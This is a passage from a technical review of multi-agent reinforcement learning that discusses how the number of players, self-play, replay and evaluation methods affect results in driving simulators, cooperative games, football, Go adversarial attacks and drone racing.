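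Cornelisse and colleagues varied the number of training scenes from 100 to 100,000 and found no significant performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar scenes with 10,000 or more. They did not vary the number of cars. Many of the worst collision rates came from intersections, fast highways and crowded scenes. This suggests that density makes driving harder, but crowded scenes also tend to have more complicated roads.

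### TerraZero and the meaning of speed

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that its traffic simulator runs at 1.3 million agent-steps per second on one server GPU and 2.8 million on eight, which is about 2.2 times as fast. It reaches these speeds while simulating cars, pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights.

Wu and colleagues list Gigaflow at 530,000 agent-steps per second on eight GPUs, which would make TerraZero about five times as fast. That figure is without advantage filtering, which raises Gigaflow's rate to 1.2 million. Differences in step length also change the comparison.

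| System, on eight GPUs | Agent-steps per second | Driving time per step | Driving time simulated per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow, with filtering | 1.2 million | 0.3 s | 360,000 s |
| TerraZero | 2.8 million | 0.1 s | 280,000 s |

TerraZero makes more decisions per second, while Gigaflow simulates more driving. Neither measure alone is enough to rank their speed, because short steps allow finer control and long steps simulate more traffic for the same computation. The two systems may also have used different GPUs.

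Headline speeds can differ even more from the speeds reached in training. GPUDrive's developers reported about a million steps per second, but Wu and colleagues measured 22,000 in their own setup. That is close to the rate in Cornelisse and colleagues' training run, which produced 2 billion steps in a day, or about 23,000 per second.

TerraZero's policy scored 94.2 on nuPlan's Val14 test, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. It also scored 70.9 on InterPlan, a set of unusual situations such as accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians, where the best earlier planner scored 63.7. Its training settings list 512 agents across 32 worlds on each GPU, an average of 16 per world, compared with Gigaflow's 75.

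So a policy can match Gigaflow on this benchmark after training with far fewer learners in each world, but the number of learners was not the only difference. Unlike Gigaflow, TerraZero trained on nuPlan's maps. It also added parked cars, construction zones, pedestrians and drivers that follow fixed rules. The rule-based road users gave the policy something other than copies of itself to practise with, and they may have helped more than another 60 copies would have.

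TerraZero uses no long-term replay buffer either. It prioritizes the most informative parts of its latest play and corrects for the small changes in the policy while it trains on them.

### Sable: more than a thousand players on one team

The driving studies mostly fix the range of player numbers and train once, while research on cooperative teams has varied the number more directly. Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024) introduced Sable in *Performant, Memory Efficient and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In Sable, one network reads all the players' observations and chooses their actions in sequence, so each choice can take account of the earlier ones.

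An older method, the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), does this with attention, which becomes expensive in large groups. Sable replaces attention with *retention*, which keeps a running summary. When it chooses actions, the summary after player i is

$$h_i = h_{i-1} + k_i^{\top} v_i$$

and the network reads it by computing qᵢhᵢ. As in attention, q, k and v are a query, a key and a value. The summary h stays the same size however many players have contributed to it, so an extra player adds one more update instead of another comparison with everyone else. The summary also carries over from one time step to the next, with older information gradually fading, which gives the players a memory.

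With up to 512 players, Sable processed as many as 6.5 times more steps per second than MAT. Mahjoub and colleagues also report stable performance with more than a thousand players, with memory use growing in proportion to their number. At that size, however, the program has to process the players in chunks to save memory, which limits the exchange of information between observations in different chunks.

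Sable came first in 34 of 45 cooperative tasks. A few of these tasks differ mainly in team size, such as a small warehouse with two or four robots. Dividing the team's average return by the number of robots gives a rough estimate of each robot's contribution.

| Method | Standard task, 2 robots | Standard task, 4 robots | Harder task, 2 robots | Harder task, 4 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 8.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
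| MAT | 6.3 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| MAPPO | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Independent PPO | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The larger team earned more in total in every case, but return per robot fell for all four methods in the harder task and for Sable in the standard one. Every run had 20 million game steps, so the four-robot teams had twice as many agent-steps to learn from. Return per robot most likely fell because the robots got in each other's way or competed for the same deliveries. Better training can reduce these problems but may not remove them. Some estimates are noisy, especially for MAT and independent PPO.

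The players in these experiments form a single team with a common reward, and Sable trains on the games it has just played, so the experiments did not test self-play against opponents or replay of old data. Training is also easier to keep stable with a thousand cooperating players under one network than with a thousand separate learners with conflicting rewards, because a single update changes all the cooperating players together.

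### Football: training at full size or starting small

In *Scaling multi-agent reinforcement learning to full 11 versus 11 simulated robotic football*, Smit, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2023) compared training at full size with training in a small game and transferring the result. They built a fast two-dimensional football simulator and trained teams from scratch on one GPU, using PPO with a network shared among the players. Opponents included older policies from a league and slowly updated averages of the current policy.

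Agents that trained with all 22 players won more of their full-size matches than agents that had trained with four. This is some of the most direct evidence that the number of players in training matters in self-play, but it doesn't show why. The 22-player agents may have learned skills that are rarely needed with two players a side, such as keeping a formation. A full match also yields 5.5 times as many agent-steps per step of the game, so these agents would have had more training data if both runs were the same length.

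A trainer can also grow the group during training. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020) did this in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which calls the method EPC. Each stage works as follows:

1. Several groups of players train in parallel at the current size.
2. The program combines groups to make larger ones.
3. The larger groups continue training, so that their members adapt to the new size.
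4. The groups that adapt best go on to the next stage.

The selection step exists because players that succeed in a small group may not succeed in a large one. For example, a player that chases every target may do well with two teammates but get in the way when it has twenty.

Starting with a small team can help because untrained players earn rewards more often in small teams. Suppose a team earns a reward only if every member does the right thing, and an untrained player does so half the time. Four untrained players succeed once in 16 attempts on average, but 16 succeed once in 65,536, so they have almost nothing to learn from. If training in the small team raises each player's reliability to 95%, a team of 16 such players succeeds 44% of the time from the start.

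EPC's lead over the methods it was compared with grew as the groups got larger. Unlike the other studies here, it used a replay buffer, because it was built on MADDPG. Since every stage used replay, the experiments do not show whether replay became more or less useful with more players. When the group grows, stored transitions from the smaller game describe a different environment, so emptying the buffer at each stage is safest.

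### The donation game: cooperation falls as the group grows

In the *donation game*, one player can pay a cost to give another a larger benefit. Everyone is better off if everyone donates, but each player earns more in the short run by not donating. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether players could solve this problem by learning to judge one another.

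In the COOPER method, each player keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other player. Before a game, it updates its scores using those of its neighbours in a social network, a form of gossip. It then chooses whether to donate, and afterwards revises its score for its partner based on their last two encounters. The players learn both the scoring rule and how to act on the scores from the game's rewards, without being told that a high score is good or that refusing to donate deserves a low one.

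The standard experiment has 10 players and lasts 50 steps. Song and colleagues compared groups of 10, 30 and 60 players and found that cooperation fell as the group grew.

One plausible reason is that players in a large group know less about each other. The numbers below are for the case where everyone plays with a random partner at each of the same 50 steps.

| Players | Average meetings between a given pair | Scores in the whole group |
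|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 90 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 870 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 3,540 |

When most pairs meet once or never, a rule that uses the last two encounters has little history to draw on, and players must rely on gossip. Meetings are even rarer if only one pair plays at each step. A useful follow-up would lengthen the game as the group grows. With 60 players, about 330 steps would give each pair as many meetings as 50 steps give with 10 players. If cooperation recovered, the cause would be a lack of encounters; otherwise, the learning method would be the more likely problem.

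Song and colleagues call this setting self-play because all the players use the same learning method, but each player has its own network, so they are not copies of one policy. The method updates each policy from its own play. Song and colleagues do not test experience replay.

### How little evidence isolates the number of players

| Study | Players | Self-play | Replay of old data | What varied |
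|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | 1–150 | Latest copy | No | Design features, not the number of players |
| Sisask and colleagues | Up to 32 | Latest copy | No | Network design |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | Up to 64 | Latest copy | No | Number of training scenes |
| Wu and colleagues | 16 on average | Latest copy and rule-based road users | No | Training maps and hardware |
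| Mahjoub and colleagues | 2 to over 1,000 | No, one cooperative team | No | Team size, method and task |
| Smit and colleagues | 4 or 22 | Current and past policies | No | Number of players in training |
| Long and colleagues | Grows in stages | Several groups learning together | Yes | Group size and training method |
| Song and colleagues | 10, 30 or 60 | Separate learners with one method | No | Group size |

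None of these studies compares replay with fresh data at several group sizes. In the closest evidence, MARR's heavy reuse of old data helped MADDPG only in the smallest group tested, and Zhao and Li found joint importance weights less reliable in large groups, even with recent data. Both results fit the theory that old data become harder to use as players are added, but they are too few to show how quickly that happens or whether better methods could prevent it.

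The missing experiment would take little compute. Researchers could train on one driving task at constant traffic density, with 2, 8, 32, 64 and 128 players per world, and stop every run after the same number of agent-steps. Cornelisse and colleagues' cars came close to their best performance after a billion agent-steps, so ten runs of that length at each of the five sizes would total 50 billion. That would take about 11 hours on one GPU at TerraZero's speed, or 25 days at the speed of the GPUDrive run. Repeating the experiment with a replay buffer would take longer, because off-policy methods usually make more updates per step, but it would directly test how the value of old data changes with the number of players.

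## Judging the result against unfamiliar players and larger groups

Most of the driving policies trained only with copies of themselves, so their training results are weak evidence of how they would do with anyone else. A trainer can find out with five tests, starting with the players most like the policy itself:

1. Play it against old checkpoints from its own run.
2. Train again from other random seeds and mix players from the separate runs. Researchers call this *cross-play*.
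3. Play it against held-out opponents that it never met in training, such as scripted programs, recordings of people or language models.
4. Freeze it and train a new opponent only to beat it.
5. Put more players in the game than it trained with.

Held-out opponents no longer provide a fair test if the trainer uses them to choose settings. If someone keeps whichever of 50 checkpoints does best against a certain bot, they have in effect trained against that bot and need a different one for the test.

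### Why one rating is not enough

The first test produces a large table of results, which people usually reduce to one rating per player. In the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as Elo, the chance that player i beats player j depends only on the difference between their ratings r:

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

A program then finds the ratings that make the recorded results most likely.

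Suppose agent A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Any one of these results alone would put the winner 147 Elo points ahead. But each agent wins half of its games overall, 70% against one rival and 30% against the other, so the best fit gives all three the same rating. The Elo formula then predicts 50% for every pairing, which is wrong by 20 percentage points. Playing more games would not help, because a single number per player cannot represent a cycle.

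### Exploding Kittens: two ways of counting, two winners

Ananda Kumar (2026), in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, measured how much this matters in the card game Exploding Kittens, where a player loses by drawing the one exploding card without holding a Defuse card. Ten training runs of 1.25 million games each, using five training recipes, produced 100 checkpoints. The evaluation narrowed these down in stages.

| Stage | Agents | Games per pair | Total games | Standard error of an even result |
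|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five qualifiers, one per recipe | 20 in each | 300 | 285,000 | 2.9 points |
| Combined round robin | Best 50 | 500 | 612,500 | 2.2 points |
| Playoff | Best 20 | 2,000 | 380,000 | 1.1 points |

Playing 2,000 games between every pair of the 100 checkpoints would have taken 9.9 million games, almost eight times as many as were played. In each pair, each agent moved first in half the games, which is essential because the first player wins 63.4% of the time. In training, however, the learner always moved first, so the agents may be weaker than necessary when moving second.

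The best agent depended on how Ananda Kumar counted wins. These are the two leading candidates in the round robin of 50:

| | Share of games won | Opponents beaten, of 49 | Against its easiest opponent | Against its hardest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First by games won | 58.5% | 38 | 76% | 37% |
| First by opponents beaten | 57.0% | 47 | 70% | 49% |

The agent with the most wins got many of them against weak opponents and ranked only eighth by number of opponents beaten. In the playoff, which excluded the weak opponents, it lost to 11 of its 19 rivals, while another agent beat all 19. Ranking agents by total wins makes sense if the policy will face the same mixture of opponents after training. If the trainer doesn't know which opponents the policy will face, its result against the hardest opponent is a better guide.

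Among the top 20 agents in the round robin, 15% of trios formed a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. If coin tosses decided every pairing, 25% would. Some of the cycles must be due to chance, since many pairings were nearly even. But in 26 of the 190 pairings, the lower-rated agent won by enough that the 95% interval excluded an even result. Chance alone would produce at most about five such cases.

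One comparison tested two versions of a training recipe that differed in how they chose opponents. The pool held the learner's past copies and a fixed set of outsiders: agents from earlier training, a rule-based bot and a player that moves at random. The plain version used a sampling rule that could choose either kind of opponent. The other version chose only from the outsiders 40% of the time and used the plain version's rule the rest of the time. Two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, then played against the finished agents with exactly the information that the agents had.

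| | Plain version | With the 40% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the playoff | 5 | 3 |
| Average place in the playoff, out of 20 | 14.0 | 17.7 |
| Language models' win rate against them | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Their win rate against the rule-based bot | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Their win rate against the random player | 89.7% | 93.9% |

More practice against outsiders made the agents better against outsiders and worse against other trained agents. The best evidence comes from games against the language models, because the bot and the random player were in the training pool. Each training recipe was run with only one random seed, so the size of these effects might differ in another run.

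Across all 20 agents, playoff rank had almost no relation to results against the language models (rank correlation −0.12), so a ranking within a league can't replace a test against outside opponents. Ananda Kumar recommends reporting a rating, the number of opponents beaten and results against outside opponents, and stating which of these each headline claim is based on.

### How self-play fixes arbitrary conventions

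Cooperative games add a different problem, because a policy can be very good and still fail with a partner who does things another way. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple test in which two players have to meet at one of four equally rewarded landmarks. If the untrained players happen to meet at the northern one slightly more often, going north earns slightly more, so both copies of the policy learn to do it and soon go nowhere else. Another run may settle on the south, also by accident.

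Cross-play measures how much of a policy's success depends on such accidents. With k training runs, let J(i, j) be the return when a player from run i is paired with a player from run j. The gap is

$$G = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i J(i,i) - \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(i,j)$$

Suppose agents score 1 for meeting at the same landmark and 0 otherwise, and each training run settles on one of four landmarks at random. Partners from the same run average 1 and partners from different runs average 0.25, a gap of 0.75. DORA's separate runs in Diplomacy had a gap of this kind. The gap can't reveal differences between runs in a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, because both averages are always break-even. The trainer should instead look for individual pairings in which one run loses badly to another.

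A policy with a small gap can still fail with unfamiliar partners, because separate runs can share a habit. In Overcooked, a game in which two chefs carry onions to a pot, cook soup and serve it, Teiletche and colleagues trained a "cooperator" with a group of frozen partners and then tested it with scripted partners that had fixed habits. When the training partners were self-play agents from several seeds, nearly all of them specialised in fetching onions, so the cooperator never had to do that job and never learned it. With at least one of the scripted partners, the team served no soup. The self-play agents would probably still have scored well in cross-play with each other.

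Their own method, PopGen, obtains more varied partners from a language model:

1. The model writes many descriptions of how somebody might play, then selects the best ones.
2. It turns each description into a program that plays the game.
3. A second model watches the program play and judges whether it behaves as described. If not, the first model revises the program using written feedback.
4. The cooperator trains with the finished programs, and plays more often with those it does badly with.

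The table gives the team's average reward with whichever held-out partner suited the cooperator least.

| Training partners | Meeting at a landmark | Foraging | Predator–prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents from several seeds | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |
| The same, plus their earlier checkpoints | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| Agents rewarded for varied actions (MEP) | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
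| Agents chosen for working badly together (CoMeDi) | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |
| PopGen's programs | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |

Adding earlier checkpoints hardly helped, since a partly trained agent that fetches onions plays the same role as the fully trained one. PopGen's partners gave the best result in every column, but the Overcooked result had a standard deviation of 44.6 over five runs, so some cooperators did far worse than the average.

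Variety mattered more than the number of partners. In a further Overcooked experiment, the training group always had eight members, but some were duplicates. With one or two distinct behaviours, every cooperator scored close to zero with its worst partner. Three behaviours were enough for a large improvement, and average reward levelled off after four. All the test partners were scripts, so it is still unknown whether the cooperators would work equally well with people.

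The differences in the foraging column are much smaller. In that task, players mainly have to arrive at the same food together, so they have fewer chances to form incompatible habits. A similar reason may explain a result that seems to contradict the others. In their drone-and-observer task, LeRoy and Kolb took the team with separate PPO networks and replaced one player per game with a newcomer trained with a form of Q-learning. The average reward was 129, about the same as without the newcomer. Rotating partners of different kinds during training raised the average reward with the newcomer to 175, but it took three times as many steps in total, and the difference in reward was not statistically significant.

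LeRoy and Kolb conclude that independent learners had learned the game and not just how to play with their own team, perhaps because their partners' behavior kept changing and left no fixed habits to rely on. That is plausible, but the test was undemanding. Three of the four players were still old teammates, and the standard deviations were above 150, so the test could easily have missed a substantial benefit from varied partners.

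### Half an hour of human driving

People have already chosen the conventions of driving, and a newcomer has to adopt them. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, note that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. This could work well if all the other drivers were copies of the same policy.

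They first train a small network to imitate recorded human drivers, then freeze it as an *anchor*. A second network learns by self-play with PPO and the simplest possible reward: 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. In every situation o that this policy π meets, it also pays a penalty for differing from the anchor τ:

$$\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)$$

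This resembles the penalty in magnetic mirror descent, with human behaviour as the magnet. Suppose the anchor would wait at a crossing 80% of the time. The penalty is 0.19λ for a policy that waits half the time and 1.91λ for one that waits 5% of the time. Small departures from human habits therefore incur a small penalty, which extra reward can outweigh, but almost never doing what people usually do incurs a large one.

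Self-play generated 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer GPU. The researchers then tested the policies in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes. In one test the policy drove every car, and in the second it drove a single car while everyone else repeated the movements of real road users. The replayed cars cannot react and sometimes hit the policy's car from behind, so for the second test the table counts only collisions that the policy's car caused.

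| Human driving data | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions among replayed people | Off the road among replayed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days, imitation only | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. The remaining collisions were milder, with the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. But cars with an anchor left the road about twice as often and took 64 steps to finish a trip instead of 38, so part of the improvement may come from driving more slowly. In the 200 hardest scenes, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

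Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies directly among the replayed drivers. These policies caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of the replay tests, a lower rate than any policy in the table, but collided in 0.8–1.2% of cases when driving among copies of themselves.

A much larger anchor doesn't seem to be necessary. The anchor in *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) was a model trained on a large collection of human driving, and agents received an added reward for actions to which that model gave a high probability. This raised their score on a Waymo benchmark, which measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recordings, from 0.710 to 0.741, compared with 0.766 for the best pure imitation. In the 30-minute study the corresponding figures were 0.680, 0.725 and 0.755. Each anchor closed somewhat more than half of the gap to imitation, though the two studies differ in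 too many ways for a precise comparison.

Gigaflow showed that the same result is possible without human data. But Cornelisse and colleagues point out that it needed nine separately tuned reward terms and a good deal of randomisation. Collecting half an hour of human recordings is probably easier than designing that reward.

### Training an adversary against a Go champion

Held-out opponents find only the weaknesses that they happen to hit, whereas an adversary can search for them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time, which had learned through self-play. Their method works as follows:

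1. They freeze KataGo and give the adversary a new network with random weights.
2. The adversary plays KataGo and learns only from its own moves, since it should learn to beat KataGo rather than to copy it.
3. When the adversary looks ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. It starts against an early, weak KataGo checkpoint. Each time it wins often enough, it moves on to a later checkpoint or one that searches more deeply.

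The first adversary, trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After blocking that trick, the researchers trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. With less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, this adversary won more than 97% of games against a version that searched enough to be superhuman. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

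If the players alternate colours, equilibrium play wins half of the games, so an adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. An adversary's win rate gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If one adversary fails, a better one might still succeed, so a report of a failed attack should state how much compute the attack used.

The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs easily beat the adversary, so the three form a cycle. Other programs shared KataGo's weakness. Human experts learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

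*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examines whether further training can close the gap. It tests three defences, each against adversaries trained specifically to beat it.

| Defence | Against known attacks | Against new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Start some self-play games from positions with rings | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost 91% of games to a trick without rings; a stronger version still lost 56% to a larger ring, at 65,536 positions per move |
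| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender train in turn | Usually beat every earlier attacker when it searched enough | Lost 81% of games to a new adversary that used under 5% of the defender's compute |
| Replace KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer | – | Still lost to ring attacks |

Tseng and colleagues point out that, in the nine-round defence, the defender's store of recent games was large enough to include all the earlier rounds. This would explain why it didn't forget how to beat earlier attackers. Judged against old opponents, the training had worked. But the defender had learned separate answers to particular rings rather than the general idea, which people pick up quickly, so replaying old attacks protected it only from those attacks.

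Two very different kinds of network had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused it. An opponent with identical strength and reasoning gives a program little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge. They did not test this explanation, which would require training a program of similar strength against much more varied opponents.

Researchers can also search for weaknesses without training an adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for game situations in which a fixed policy makes mistakes. MADRID needs no training, so it takes less compute and can be used as a first step.

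### Racing drones, from one to eight

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) ran most of these tests on a single policy in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The policy flies small drones at up to 22 metres per second around a 75-metre indoor track with seven gates. A race lasts three laps, and a drone that crashes is normally out of the race.

Each training race had four drones, of which one was learning. Its rivals came from two sources:

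- With probability 75%, the program drew them from the learner's own checkpoints. It saved about 55 over the run and favoured recent ones.
- Otherwise it drew them from 20 fixed policies. Four had trained alone for the fastest lap and ignored other drones. The other 16 came from a run in which four separate PPO learners had trained together.

At first the learning drone could neither see its rivals nor collide with them, so it could learn the track before it had to race around other drones. Training used PPO without a replay buffer and took 200 million steps and 27 hours on one GPU, not counting the time to train the 20 fixed policies. The 200 million steps came from the learning drone alone, so three quarters of the simulated flying produced no training data.

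The researchers compared five training methods in 64,000 simulated races, with four checkpoints from each method in changing line-ups. Policies trained alone were fastest, at 4.93 seconds per lap, but crashed in most of their races. Policies trained only against past copies of themselves took 5.06 seconds and completed about 80% of the course on average. The league policy took 4.96 seconds and completed more of the course than any other. The line-ups favoured it somewhat, because they included the two kinds of policy that had been in its league. The policies trained alone still took the largest share of first places, so they would be the better choice if only winning mattered.

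The policy then flew real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. Completion is the average share of the 21 gates that a drone passed before crashing or finishing.

| Race | Policy's completion | Schaepper's completion |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% (13 flights) | 100% (10 flights) |
| One drone against Schaepper | 100% (5 flights) | 53% (5 flights) |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 92% (12 flights) | 58% (4 flights) |
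| Four drones, no human | 91% (12 flights) | – |

The policy performed well against people, who were a new kind of opponent for it. But the comparison with Schaepper is less even than it looks. The policy received every drone's position from cameras around the room, while he saw only the view from his own drone. He also reported that falling behind at the start pushed him to take risks, and there were only nine races.

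Coordination learned in training can be narrow. The four PPO learners that had trained together almost never collided when they raced one another, because each had learned its own line through the gates. When Geles and colleagues filled all four places with copies of one learner, completion fell to about 60% because all four drones tried to fly the same line. This test was harsher than LeRoy and Kolb's, which replaced only one of four players, and drone racing depends much more on who goes where.

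In the last test, the researchers raced identical copies of a policy in groups of one to eight, although none had trained with more than four. In groups of four, the league policy and the one trained only on its past copies both completed about 90% of the gates. In larger groups, the league policy's completion rate fell less, so the variety in its league seems to have helped with larger groups as well as with unfamiliar players. Its rate still fell gradually to 56% in groups of eight, an average of about 12 of the 21 gates per drone.

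Part of that decline is unavoidable, since a drone in a group of eight has seven rivals to avoid instead of three. If the risk of crashing were constant throughout the race and proportional to the number of rivals, completion would fall from 90% to about 79%. The actual drop was much larger. But risk may well grow faster than the number of rivals, even for a policy that has practised in such crowds, because dodging one drone can mean hitting another.

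Measuring how much of the loss comes from unfamiliarity would require training a policy with eight drones on the same track. The network would not need to change, because its attention encoder accepts any number of rivals. A version that joined the rivals' data into one fixed list did badly even with four drones, and hit gates more often than it hit other drones. For races with eight drones, varying the number during training, as Gigaflow did with cars, would be better than relying on a policy trained only against three rivals.
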